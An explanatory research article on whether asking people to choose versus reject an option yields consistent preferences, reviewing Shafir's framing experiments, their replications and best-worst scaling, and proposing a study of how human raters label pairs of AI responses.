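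Chandrashekar and Feldman cite their team's record as evidence that old materials can still work. The team has completed more than 120 replications of classic findings, mostly with the original materials and little or no adjustment, and reports a success rate above 60%. One success was a replication of another Shafir paper, a 1997 study of how people confuse sums of money with what the money can buy. The replicators left its 1990s prices and salaries unchanged, and three of its four effects were about as large as before, while the fourth was larger. This record shows that age alone doesn't ruin materials, but it can't show that these particular descriptions of parents still work. A theory that depends on the balance of good and bad features is also more vulnerable to changing tastes than most.

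Shafir and Cheek had suggested that replicators should preferably work with the original authors when revising old materials. The rejoinder cites *Many Labs 5*, in which researchers reran ten replications that the original authors had criticised, after revising the procedures in consultation with those authors. The revised procedures gave almost the same effect sizes as the unrevised ones. This is a reasonable argument against requiring the original authors' involvement for a fair test, but the evidence comes from ten other findings.

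The remaining argument is about falsifiability. Chandrashekar and Feldman write that if researchers can blame any failure on changed circumstances, no result could count against the hypothesis, and that a finding that needs fresh materials for every time and place is of little practical use. Shafir and Cheek's feature ratings partly answer this, because they are a test that materials can fail before anyone sees the choices. An experimenter could rate the features, predict which sums will exceed 100%, and be wrong. But this works only if the experimenter fixes the rule in advance.

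The rejoinder therefore recommends Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the methods and a journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. This would also have committed the replicators' critics to a view of the methods before they saw the results. In one of the team's own experiments, people who learned that a replication had failed rated its chances of success lower than people who had not seen the outcome, even though they were told to ignore the outcome.

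### Do the new versions confirm the finding?

These results confirm a narrow version of the finding. Shafir and Cheek chose features by their ratings and then tested the new problems on new people, so the results did not come from searching old data for a favourable pattern. An excess of 6.6 standard errors is also too large to be the best of a few attempts. With a suitable pair of options, the same option can still be chosen by most people asked to choose and rejected by most people asked to reject.

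These results don't confirm that an enriched option will usually get more than its share. That claim is about pairs in general, and a researcher who writes pairs to suit the hypothesis learns little about how often such pairs occur. In his 2018 commentary, as Chandrashekar and Feldman quote it, Shafir described writing enriched options that people preferred and then adding bad features so that people would reject them as well. Developers instead sample pairs of AI responses from a model, and nobody makes sure that one response is neutral throughout and the other has striking merits and faults. The two large replications used materials that nobody had adjusted for the present day, and the effect was mostly absent outside the lotteries.

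The new versions also don't show that the 1993 percentages were accurate in 1993. Chandrashekar and colleagues could not test students from that period, and the ratings that might have linked the old study to the new ones are lost.

A test by an independent team could settle more than one by the original parties, but none appears on record. In late August 2026, the online replication atlas run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, listed no replication of Shafir and Cheek's paper (FORRT, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*), although FORRT cautions that the atlas may not include every attempt. The atlas lists three replications of Shafir's 1993 paper. It classes those by Klein and colleagues and by Chandrashekar and colleagues as failed, and the one by Shafir and Cheek as mixed.

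In a useful test, researchers would preregister a rule for which ratings count as good, bad and neutral, and apply it to a large pool of rated features. A computer would then draw many pairs of options, for several kinds of decision, so that nobody could favour pairs that seemed likely to work. About 1,050 people per pair would give a 90% chance of detecting a sum of 110%.

A team should also use the same sample to compare the old and new wordings. So far, the original custody problem has failed to replicate with some samples, and the rewritten versions have succeeded with others, on a different website. If the team randomly assigned participants to the old or new version, any difference in the sums would have to come from the wording.

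Most importantly, the pairs should include enriched options that people find less attractive than the alternative. For these options too, the compatibility hypothesis predicts that the percentage choosing the option and the percentage rejecting it will sum to more than 100%, while the accentuation hypothesis predicts a sum below 100%. In the two replications, most people passed over three enriched options when choosing. These were *Many Labs 2*'s custody parent, the holiday spot and the council candidate, and their sums were 93%, 96% and 80%, respectively. Shafir and Cheek's rewritten parents were both popular, so their studies did not test this case.

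## Which explanation fits the data?

The compatibility hypothesis can't explain why the replications' sums fall below 100% for unpopular enriched options, but two other accounts can. The accentuation hypothesis holds that people distinguish more sharply between the better and worse options when choosing than when rejecting. The other account is that some people asked which option to reject mistakenly name the one they want, or guess.

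### Ganzach's opposite result and Wedell's answer

The dispute began with a 1995 experiment, described by Chen, in which the decision researcher Yoav Ganzach showed people sets of three job candidates and asked them to choose or reject one. Each set had an enriched candidate, an impoverished one and a filler that was clearly not the intended answer. People favoured the enriched candidates more when rejecting than when choosing, the reverse of Shafir's finding. Ganzach attributed this to commitment, arguing that people look harder for faults when they choose because they have to live with the candidate they accept.

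Wedell noticed in 1997 that Shafir's enriched options were mostly more attractive than their rivals, while Ganzach's were less attractive. For each problem, Wedell averaged the enriched option's chosen share and its kept share, used the average as a measure of attractiveness, and plotted both shares against it. In the combined data, the line for choosing was steeper. Wedell then ran a new experiment with 26 problems, whose averages ranged from 30% to 70%, and found the same pattern, with slopes of 1.20 for choosing and 0.82 for rejecting. An enriched option with an average of 60% was therefore chosen about 62% of the time and kept about 58% of the time, while one with an average of 40% was chosen about 38% of the time and kept about 42% of the time.

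Wedell thought that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and that looking for a justification accentuates the difference between the options. People who are choosing therefore give more weight to the advantages of an option that is better overall and to the disadvantages of one that is worse. Chen and Proctor (2017), in *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect*, also support accentuation, but they argue that it occurs because rejecting is harder and leaves people less attention for telling the options apart.

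### What each account predicts

Accentuation and reversal errors both move the kept share towards 50%, while compatibility lowers it for an enriched option. The table shows the kept share each account predicts for three kinds of pair. The reversal column assumes that 20% of the people in the reject frame answer backwards.

| Pair | Chosen share | Compatibility | Accentuation | 20% reversal errors |
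|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched option, popular | 70% | Below 70%, possibly below 50% | Between 50% and 70% | 62% |
| Enriched option, unpopular | 30% | Below 30% | Between 30% and 50% | 38% |
| Neither option enriched, one better | 70% | 70% | Between 50% and 70% | 62% |

Pairs with an unpopular enriched option and pairs with no enriched option both separate compatibility from the other two accounts. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, a 2025 commentary by Ganzach, recommends testing both kinds. If rejecting is merely noisier than choosing, the frames should disagree whenever one option is better than the other, whether or not either is enriched.

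According to the commentary, if noise in the reject frame moves the more popular option's kept share r points towards 50%, that option's sum is 100 + r and the other option's is 100 − r.

### Three problems from the 2021 replication

When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated Shafir's problems, three of the two-option problems showed a clear difference between the frames. In the first lottery pair, 81.7% picked the enriched lottery when asked to choose one, and 68.7% kept it when asked to reject one. The shares were 85.2% and 66.6% for the enriched lottery in the second pair, and 9.3% and 29.1% for the enriched council candidate. In all three problems, the majority preferred the same option under both questions, but by a smaller margin under rejection, as accentuation predicts. Compatibility correctly predicts the lottery results but not the candidate result.

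The team also ran Wedell's analysis on the seven two-option problems, using a logistic regression, which models the odds of favouring the enriched option. The slope was 6.97 in the choose frame and 3.02 in the reject frame. (The published table labels the frames the other way round, but only this assignment reproduces the percentages.)

Wedell's measure of attractiveness comes from the same answers it is supposed to explain, so the replication team repeated the analysis with each person's own ratings of the options, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each extra point by which someone rated the enriched option above the other option multiplied the odds of favouring it by about 2.7 in the choose frame and about 1.6 in the reject frame. People gave these ratings just after deciding, so they may have adjusted them to fit their answer, but this would have happened in both frames.

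Reversal errors fit the same numbers. Let p be the share who choose an option, and let e be the share of the reject group who answer backwards. The people who keep the option are those who want it and answer correctly, plus those who don't want it and answer backwards:

kept share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Rearranging gives the error rate needed to turn a chosen share into a kept share:

e = (p − kept share) / (2p − 1)

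The share of people answering backwards would have to be 20.5% (13.0 / 63.4) for the first lottery pair, 26.4% for the second, and 24.3% for the candidates. If people guessed instead, the share of guessers would have to be twice as large, between 41% and 53%, because half of all guesses are right.

The three rates are close enough that a single rate might fit the whole study. The best-fitting rate across the seven problems is 24%, and the table compares its predictions with the results.

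| Problem | Chosen | Kept | Predicted kept share, 24% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 52.5% | 52.2% |
| Holiday spot | 44.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| Course | 54.5% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Lotteries, first pair | 81.7% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Lotteries, second pair | 85.2% | 66.6% | 68.3% |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Council candidates | 9.3% | 29.1% | 28.8% |

Six of the seven predictions are within about two points of the result. The prediction for the course problem is off by seven points, nearly three standard errors, perhaps because postponing a course isn't the opposite of taking it now.

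The close fit doesn't show that a quarter of people misread the question, because another explanation fits about as well. Everyone may have understood the question but been worse at telling the options apart when rejecting. If this cut the log odds to 43% of their value in the choose frame (the ratio of the two slopes above), the predicted kept shares for the lotteries and the candidate would be 66%, 68% and 27%.

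The team's data are public, and individual ratings could help separate the two explanations. Someone who rates one option 5 and the other 0 should rarely make a mistake through weak discrimination, but could still misread the question. If the kept share levels off well below 100% even for people with very lopsided ratings, reversal errors are the more likely cause.

### How often people answer backwards

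Chen's experiments measured reversal errors directly. In one, students thought aloud while working through 30 problems, 26 of them Wedell's. Of the 20 students asked to reject, 12 treated the first problem as asking which option to choose, until the experimenter corrected them.

Chen then built an online version with safeguards. The word "choose" or "reject" appeared in bold red, and participants began with a practice question with an obvious answer, a certain $60 win against a certain $60 loss. Anyone who got it wrong saw a warning. Among Mechanical Turk workers, 48 of 302 in the reject frame (16%) rejected the certain win, while 5 of 302 in the choose frame (2%) chose the certain loss. Among students, the figures were 31 of 299 and 4 of 304. Preferring to win $60 doesn't require weighing merits and faults, so nearly all the extra mistakes in the reject frame must be misreadings.

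In another experiment, Chen asked people to rate how likely they would be to choose, or to reject, a lottery with a guaranteed $60 prize. A third of those asked about rejecting it gave the maximum rating of 10.

Chen reports Wedell's two slopes for each experiment. The formula above converts them into an equivalent error rate, the share of backwards answers that would produce the whole difference between the frames.

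| Experiment | Slope, choosing | Slope, rejecting | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedell, 1997 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 16% |
| Chen, students online, plain wording | 1.30 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Chen, students online, safeguards | 1.18 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Chen, Mechanical Turk, safeguards | 1.07 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Chen, laboratory, eye-tracking | 1.20 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Chen, laboratory, thinking aloud | 1.04 | 1.00 | 2% |

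The misreading rate needed to explain the results is almost the same for the plain online version as for the 2021 replication, which also ran online with no practice question. With the safeguards, the students' rate fell by about a third. Misreading therefore caused part of the difference between the frames, but probably not all of it, because the difference remained among people who had answered a practice question and been warned if they got it wrong.

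The eye-tracking experiment supports the same conclusion. Its 48 participants had the practice question and reminders from the experimenter, but the difference was still as large as in Wedell's data. It disappeared only when people thought aloud. Chen attributes this to the need to give reasons, which fits Wedell's idea that justification sharpens a comparison. But only 20 people thought aloud in each frame, and the two slopes add up to 2 by construction, so they can't show whether thinking aloud made the rejecters sharper or the choosers less so.

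### Results that noise cannot produce

Guessing, accentuation and reversal errors can't explain the 1993 result for the council candidates. When asked to choose, 21% of people chose the enriched candidate, but when asked to reject, only 8% kept him. The preference against him was therefore stronger under rejection, where accentuation and reversal errors both predict a weaker one. The formula for reversal errors gives an error rate of −22%, which is impossible. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 13-point gap is about 3.7 standard errors. Compatibility predicts the stronger preference, because his bragging and hidden tax records should count for more when people look for reasons to reject.

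Ganzach overlooks this problem in his commentary. He writes that compatibility and accentuation explain Shafir's original results equally well, and that the enriched option was the more attractive in each of Shafir's tasks. Both statements are wrong for the enriched candidate, whom large majorities turned down under either question, but fair for the other six two-option problems in that study.

In the 1993 data, the kept share was 10 to 25 points below the chosen share in all seven two-option problems, whether or not the enriched option was popular. In the 2021 data, the kept share was typically about half as far from 50% as the chosen share, whether the chosen share was above or below 50%. The 1993 pattern looks like compatibility and the 2021 pattern like accentuation or noise, although the 1993 evidence depends heavily on one unpopular candidate.

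Ganzach's commentary treats compatibility and accentuation as separate processes that can operate together. Compatibility depends on how much an option's features vary, and accentuation on how good they are on average. Ganzach suggests that Shafir's students, who attended Princeton, had attention to spare for the harder rejecting task, while Mechanical Turk workers had less motivation and weaker verbal skills, so their rejections were noisier and accentuation dominated. This could reconcile the datasets, but it fits poorly with Chen's results, in which Mechanical Turk workers showed a smaller difference between frames than university students did on the same questionnaire. Ganzach does cite evidence that the quality of Mechanical Turk data has declined over the years.

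The 1993 result did not disappear in the three-lottery problem, since the enriched lottery's sum is about 112% after the correction for double rejections. The commentary assumes that it disappeared and applies the same idea to explain why, arguing that a more complex task makes rejection noisier.

According to Ganzach's commentary, every later study with Shafir's design supports accentuation over compatibility, including the one by Klein and colleagues. But that study is weak support. In its custody problem, 45.5% chose the enriched parent, and 52.4% kept that parent when asked which parent to reject, which averages to 49%. With two parents so evenly matched, accentuation predicts almost no difference between the frames. Noise would have moved the kept share towards 50% but not past it, yet the kept share was about three standard errors above 50%. A habit of picking whichever parent came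 first explains this better.

A kept share on the opposite side of 50% from the chosen share is also the best evidence for compatibility. In Shafir and Cheek's custody problem with both parents rewritten, 71% of the choose group awarded custody to the enriched parent, while 43% of the reject group left it with that parent. Accentuation also predicts a drop, but not one this large, because weaker discrimination can bring 71% down towards 50% but not below it. Reversal errors could explain the drop only if two-thirds of the reject group answered backwards. The evidence is only suggestive, since the kept share was a little over two standard errors below 50%.

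### What people think about when rejecting

Chen's think-aloud recordings partly support Shafir's idea that people look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting. Students mentioned an option's good features about equally often, in 16.0 of 30 problems when choosing and 15.6 when rejecting. They mentioned its bad features more often when rejecting, in 11.8 problems compared with 9.5 when choosing. But their decisions were almost the same either way, so the extra attention to faults had little effect.

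The eye-tracking data don't support the idea that rejecting draws attention to bad features, since people spent no more time looking at them when rejecting than when choosing. The average fixation, a pause of the eye on one spot, lasted slightly longer when rejecting (217 milliseconds against 211), which Chen reads as a sign of extra effort.

Part of the effort may come from rephrasing the question. Chen notes that in Shafir's 1993 study, 59% of one group reported rephrasing the reject question as a choose question, while only 14% reported rephrasing in the other direction. Chen also describes an experiment by Meloy and Russo (2004), who gave people pairs of options with only good features or only bad ones and recorded their thoughts. People rephrased the task more often when it didn't match the options, as when they had to reject one of two good options or choose one of two bad ones. Someone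 who rephrases "which do you reject?" as "which do you want?" must remember to switch back before answering, or they will make a reversal error.

Laran and Wilcox (2011) make a bolder claim about deliberation in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*. They propose that people who choose think mainly about the option they already lean towards, while people who reject think mainly about the other one. On this account, rejecters end up keeping the less favoured option if it turns out to have appealing features, even when neither option is enriched.

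One experiment presented 163 students with two apartments, one at $850 a month and a similar one near nightlife at $940. Of the students asked to choose an apartment, 75.6% took the one near nightlife. Of those asked to reject one, only 30.6% kept it. Other students had first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "bargain" and "frugal", which made them lean towards the cheaper apartment. In that group, 63.9% of those asked to choose took the cheaper apartment, and 36.0% of those asked to reject kept it.

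The students also listed the features they remembered considering. Without the money words, choosers listed more features related to indulgence than to saving (5.1 against 3.0), and rejecters listed more related to saving than to indulgence (4.6 against 3.3). Rejecters took longer than choosers (18.2 seconds against 14.7) and mentioned more negative features (1.9 against 0.9), although both numbers were small.

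In a second study, 240 students said which prize they would want if they won a draw, an iPad or $300. The preference again reversed, with 64.0% of those asked to choose a prize choosing the iPad and 36.4% of those asked to reject one keeping it. When Laran and Wilcox offered a better iPad, the share choosing it rose to 89.7%, but the share keeping it hardly changed. When they instead raised the cash to $350, the share keeping the iPad fell to 12.1%, but the share choosing it hardly changed. Improving an option had a clear effect only on the people whose question led them to think about that option, as the theory predicts.

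Laran and Wilcox checked for mistakes by letting participants revise their answers 45 minutes later. Only 2 of 240 did, and nobody did in a third study with 290 students. This rules out slips that people later notice, but someone who misread "reject" once could misread it again. The size of the effect is better evidence against ordinary confusion. Confusion could explain the first study only if 88% of the rejecters who had not seen the money words had answered backwards. No error rate can explain the result for the $350 prize, which 61.1% of choosers chose but only 12.1% of rejecters kept.

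The size of the gaps between the frames is a reason for caution. They range from 28 to 58 points, much larger than the 13 to 20 points in the 2021 lottery and candidate problems, and none of these pairs had an enriched option. Several of the kept shares are also close to 100% minus the chosen shares (64.0% and 36.4%, for instance), as they would be if nearly everyone in the reject frame had named the option they wanted. Chen's much larger samples, which covered varied everyday decisions, showed no such pattern.

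The studies also have conflicting results on what happens when people can't think carefully. In a fourth study, Laran and Wilcox had 274 students hold a number in memory while deciding. With a four-digit number, 68.4% chose the apartment near nightlife and 40.0% kept it when rejecting. With a nine-digit number, 52.8% chose it and 68.9% kept it. If rejecting were noisier only because people paid less attention, the heavier load should have left the kept share near 50%. Chen imposed a deadline that roughly halved the average decision time, but the difference between choosing and rejecting stayed about the same.

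### Which accounts change the winner?

For preference labels, it matters most whether a kept share can cross 50%. Reversal errors can move it across only if more than half the raters make them, and accentuation narrows the lead without reversing it. For example, if 80% of raters would pick a response as better, and 24% of the raters asked for the worse response answer backwards, about 66% of that group's answers will still favour the same response.

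Asking which response is worse gives a smaller margin, so with few raters some labels will come out wrong. A majority of three raters would favour the more popular response 90% of the time when asked which is better, and 73% when asked which is worse. Adding raters would bring both figures close to 100%.

Compatibility can change which response wins, because it moves every undecided rater in the same direction. With Shafir and Cheek's rewritten descriptions of the parents, choosing and rejecting would give opposite labels, and adding raters would make both labels more certain.

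## Do human raters pick the worst option by the same standard as the best?

The evidence so far comes from decisions about parents, lotteries, apartments and job candidates. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for AI responses, in which half the raters, chosen at random, pick the better of two responses and the other half pick the worse.

Existing preference data can't fill the gap, because developers ask raters only for the better response. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating how models learn from human feedback, asked raters to decide "which response is better" and let them mark either one as better or slightly better. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gave raters only two answers, "A is Better" and "B is Better".

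The closest work on AI data varies the wording of the prompts people rate, not the question they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing and compared each person's two ratings. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. Some of that gap may be ordinary inconsistency, which the dataset can't measure because nobody rated an identical prompt twice. The paired prompts also weren't exact paraphrases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to raise a reactor's reactivity while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rating of 0 is hard to defend, but the second request does sound more like engineering.

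### Picking the best and the worst of four

More direct evidence comes from best-worst scaling, a survey method in which people see a small set of items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. The choice researcher Louviere developed it in 1991 as a way to rank many items with less work than comparing every pair. If someone picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C beat D. Two answers therefore give five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C.

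In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using two methods. In one, workers rated each term from −4 to 4, and in the other, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses the same kind of score for the intensity of emotion in text.

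Each method used about 64,000 answers. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the answers at random into two halves, scored every term from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The advantage was largest for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. The rating scale did worse partly because people used it inconsistently. When the same worker rated a term twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

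This is good evidence that the combined score is reproducible, but it doesn't show that people use the same standard for both picks. If everyone consistently picked the best term for its merits and the worst for its faults, the two halves of the data would still agree. The score can also obscure the mismatch that Shafir studied. An enriched item that 40% of people pick as best and 40% pick as worst scores zero, the same as an impoverished item that nobody picks as either.

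Sentiment is also an easy case, since "most negative" is the opposite end of the scale from "most positive". But an AI response can be both the most useful and the most dangerous in its set.

### One value behind both answers

Researchers who analyse best-worst data usually assume that each option has one value, v, which raises its chance of being the best pick and lowers its chance of being the worst pick. Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed the theory for several families of such models. In the common version, the probabilities are

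P(pick i as best) = e^(vᵢ) / (sum of e^(v) over all the options)

P(pick i as worst) = e^(−vᵢ) / (sum of e^(−v) over all the options)

The only difference is the minus sign. The table applies the formulas to four invented responses.

| Response | e^v | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 44% | 11% |
| B | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| C | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| D | 1 | 11% | 44% |

With only two options, the formulas always give the same probability for picking one as best and the other as worst. If a rater sees just A and D, the chance of picking A as best is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the chance of picking D as worst is 1/(1 + 1/4), also 80%.

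With four options, the formulas imply that a response's best share multiplied by its worst share is the same for every response in the set. That product is about 0.05 here and can never exceed 1/16. Under this model, then, people can't pick the same response as best more than a quarter of the time and also as worst more than a quarter of the time. The equivalent rule for two options is that a majority can't both choose and reject the same one.

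The model can fail in two ways. People may use the same values but apply them less precisely when picking the worst. Analysts represent this by multiplying v by a number below 1 in the second formula, which moves every share towards an even split, much as accentuation does. Or people may weight the options' features differently when they pick the worst, as the compatibility hypothesis holds. Only this second failure can change which of two responses is preferred.

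### Do best and worst picks agree?

Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable*, argue that a single value for each option underlies both best and worst picks. Their participants picked the best option from a set, the worst, or both, judging areas in one experiment and mobile phones in the other. In both experiments, people showed the same preferences in every task. Options often picked as best were seldom picked as worst, both within individuals and across the group. A model of choices and response times also fitted well when the values for worst picks were the inverse of those for best picks.

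The areas experiment is a weak test of Shafir's idea because a shape's area, unlike a phone, has no separate merits and faults. But an inverse relationship between choosing and rejecting doesn't establish complementarity, which requires the two shares to sum to 100%. In the seven two-option problems that Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated, the share choosing the enriched option and the share rejecting it correlate at −0.98, yet their sums range from 80% to 119%. The response times strengthen the case for a single value, but they don't rule out modest differences in how people weigh features.

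Hawkins and colleagues also contrast their findings with the "rather different results" for accepting and rejecting options, such as buying a product or declining to buy it. A rater who picks the worse of two responses isn't turning anything down, so the task may be closer to best-worst scaling than to denying custody or giving up a lottery, which is a reason to expect a smaller mismatch for AI responses than Shafir found.

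Krucien, Sicsic and Ryan (2019), in *For better or worse?*, found a mismatch between best and worst choices in a study of people with chronic pain. They randomly assigned 156 people to say which of three support programmes they liked most and 155 to say which they liked least. Each person answered 12 such questions. The programmes differed in price and in four aspects of how well they suited the individual.

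The researchers used each group's answers to estimate how much people would pay for an improvement in each feature. The information feature was worth about £16.10 to people picking the programme they liked most and about £8.60 to people picking the one they liked least. The values of two of the four features differed significantly between the groups, and a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all four values were the same in both groups (p < 0.001).

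Each of these price estimates is the weight of a feature divided by the weight of the price. If one group had only answered more carelessly, both weights would shrink in proportion and the ratio would stay the same, so the gap points to different relative weights. For the information feature, the direction of the gap also fits the compatibility hypothesis, because price, which is purely a drawback, counted for nearly twice as much relative to information when people were looking for the worst programme.

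A separate analysis found that worst picks were noisier, with about 83% of the precision of best picks. The figure is rough because the analysis assumed that both groups weighed the features alike, which the price estimates contradict. At that ratio, if 70% of raters picked a response as better, 67% would keep it when asked for the worse one. Precision fell much further in the 2021 replication of Shafir's study, to 43% of the choose-frame value.

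The study's groups differed in age, though the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone also saw the programmes and questions in the same order, so a habit of picking the first option could have skewed the comparison.

*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* also rejects the single process, but it reports the opposite pattern of noise. People are surer about what they like least than about what they like most, and they tend to settle on the worst option before the best. The two studies may disagree because Krucien and colleagues compared people who each answered only one of the two questions, while best-worst data comes from people who answer both about the same set, and answering one can make the other easier.

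Krucien and colleagues asked a further 517 people for both the best and the worst option, and found that their answers were less consistent and relied more on shortcuts, such as ignoring some features. Another health study, *Two for the price of one* (2022), reports that preferences differ between people's first and second choices. It recommends asking only for the best option, but if researchers want a second answer, it favours asking for the next best or a full ranking over asking for the worst.

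### Why sets of four may not predict pairs

Even a clear result from sets of three or four options might not apply to a pair of AI responses. For example, in *Estimating decision rule differences between 'best' and 'worst' choices*, Geržinič, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021) analysed data in which people repeatedly removed the best and then the worst option from a set until they had ranked everything. People's best picks looked more like adding up an option's merits and faults, so that a very short journey could make up for a high price. Their worst picks looked more like minimising regret, in which an option loses points for each feature on which a rival beats it and gains little or nothing for being ahead.

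With two options, a rater who minimises regret always agrees with one who adds up the scores, because one response's lead is the other's shortfall. Suppose the long shower-head response scores 10 for usefulness and 0 for safety, and the short one scores 4 and 5. A rater who adds up the scores prefers the long response, 10 to 9. A rater who minimises regret compares how far each response falls behind. This rater also prefers the long response, because it is 5 points behind on safety while the short one is 6 points behind on usefulness.

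With a third response identical to the short one, the long response falls 5 points behind each rival, for a total regret of 10, while each short response still has a regret of 6. The regret-minimising rater now picks the long response as the worst of the three, although it still has the highest total score. So best and worst picks can follow different rules in larger sets without affecting pairwise labels.

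Worst picks always came second or fourth, after people had already removed an option, so the stage of the task could explain some of the difference between best and worst picks.

Disagreement between raters can also push a response over the limit, even when every rater is consistent. Suppose 45% of raters love a jokey response and 45% can't stand it. In a set of four, 45% of raters could pick it as best and another 45% as worst, far above the limit of a quarter on both. In a pair, differences in taste can't push the sum of the two shares above 100%.

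Best-worst scaling probably also prevents some mistakes, because seeing "most" and "least" on the same screen reminds raters that the two questions are opposites. A rater who sees only "which is worse?" can name the better response by mistake. A study of pairs can't add this safeguard by asking each rater both questions at once, because the answer to one determines the answer to the other.

### How often raters contradict themselves

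In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters favoured the same response again for 74% of 46 strong preferences and 59% of 29 slight ones. With so few comparisons, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 75% for slight ones. Even those ranges are too narrow, since each person contributed several answers. Some raters who changed their answer may have switched to "about the same", not to the other response. Because of the low agreement, the researchers dropped the slight preferences when they built and tested their model of what users like, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that had named a winner.

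Human judges also sometimes change their verdict when two answers swap places. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this happened 33% of the time on complex tasks. Their measure doesn't separate a habit of favouring one position from plain inconsistency, and it counts a change from a tie to a preference as a changed verdict.

If researchers asked the same people for the better response and, three days later, for the worse one, noise alone could make their answers contradict each other in up to about 26% of strong preferences and 41% of slight ones.

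Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to vary, which may explain part of this difference. Even so, excluding raters for inconsistency may also exclude a point of view.

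### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI responses could use the labelling interface from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, which hides which model wrote each response and has no tie option. Without ties, the share of raters who call a response better and the share who call it worse would sum to 100% if the two groups answered consistently. Half of the raters, assigned at random, would see "A is Worse" and "B is Worse" in place of the usual answers. Each rater should keep the same question throughout, since switching would make mistakes more likely. Both groups also need the same advice about which qualities matter. *AlpacaFarm* asked raters to consider whether a response was helpful and whether its language was natural, and an experimenter could keep such prompts and change only the final question.

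The responses need more preparation because, as with new versions of Shafir's problems, the researchers would first have people rate individual features, then combine the features by a rule fixed in advance. Here the features might include a maintenance schedule, a joke, a needless warning or a factual error.

Another group would rate each complete response on its own for overall quality. Those ratings would show in advance which response in each pair was more attractive, so the researchers wouldn't have to infer it from the answers they were trying to explain. To separate the rival explanations, the pool should include popular enriched responses, unpopular enriched responses, and pairs in which neither response is enriched but one is better.

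A description of a holiday spot, like those Shafir used, states its drawbacks, but a rater comparing AI responses has to notice for themselves that a cleaning tip would produce chlorine gas. Asking for the worse response may make raters check more carefully and catch errors they would otherwise miss. The long, flawed response would then lose more often under "worse", as the compatibility hypothesis predicts, but because raters noticed more of its faults, not because they gave those faults more weight. To separate these explanations, researchers could point out the errors to a random half of the raters in each group. If the mismatch disappeared for those raters, missed errors would be the cause.

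In each group, half the raters should see the enriched response on the left and half on the right. A few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct response and a meaningless one, would show how many raters pick the better response when asked for the worse, or the reverse.

Finally, some raters should return after a few days. A random half would answer the same question again, and the other half would switch to the opposite one. Contradictions in the first half measure noise, and any additional contradictions in the second half measure the effect of changing the question. If 26% of the first half contradicted themselves, each half would need about 330 people, judging one pair each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 36% in the second half.

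The number of raters for the main comparison depends heavily on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + k(1 − k)] / (p − k)²

where p is the share who pick a response as better and k is its kept share. The table gives the results for a single pair.

| Gap | Better / kept | Comparable case | Raters per group |
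|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 71% / 43% | Rewritten custody problem | 45 |
| 19 points | 64% / 45% | Custody problem in 1993 | 104 |
| 15 points | 60% / 45% | Invented shower-head pair | 170 |
| 10 points | 55% / 45% | | 390 |
| 5 points | 52.5% / 47.5% | | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 70% / 67% | Noise estimated by Krucien and colleagues | 3,760 |

Researchers could therefore easily find a large mismatch on one pair, but they would need many pairs to learn much about preference data in general. In the 2021 replication, the sums for the seven two-option problems had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If pairs of AI responses vary as much, a study would need about 50 pairs to detect an average excess of 5 points, even with an unlimited number of raters.

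With 60 pairs and 100 raters answering each question about each pair, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point average. It would need 12,000 judgments, or 12 from each of 1,000 people. In a timing study by Feng and colleagues, graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from a set that varied widely in quality. At that speed, the judgments would take 1,460 hours. At the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants, they would cost about $20,000, not counting the preliminary ratings and the repeat session.

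## Are "more helpful" and "less harmful" the same question?

Most developers ask raters only for the better response, but for some of its early training data, Anthropic asked raters to pick the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The two questions differed both in the criterion and in whether they asked for the better or the worse response.

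### Four questions about one pair

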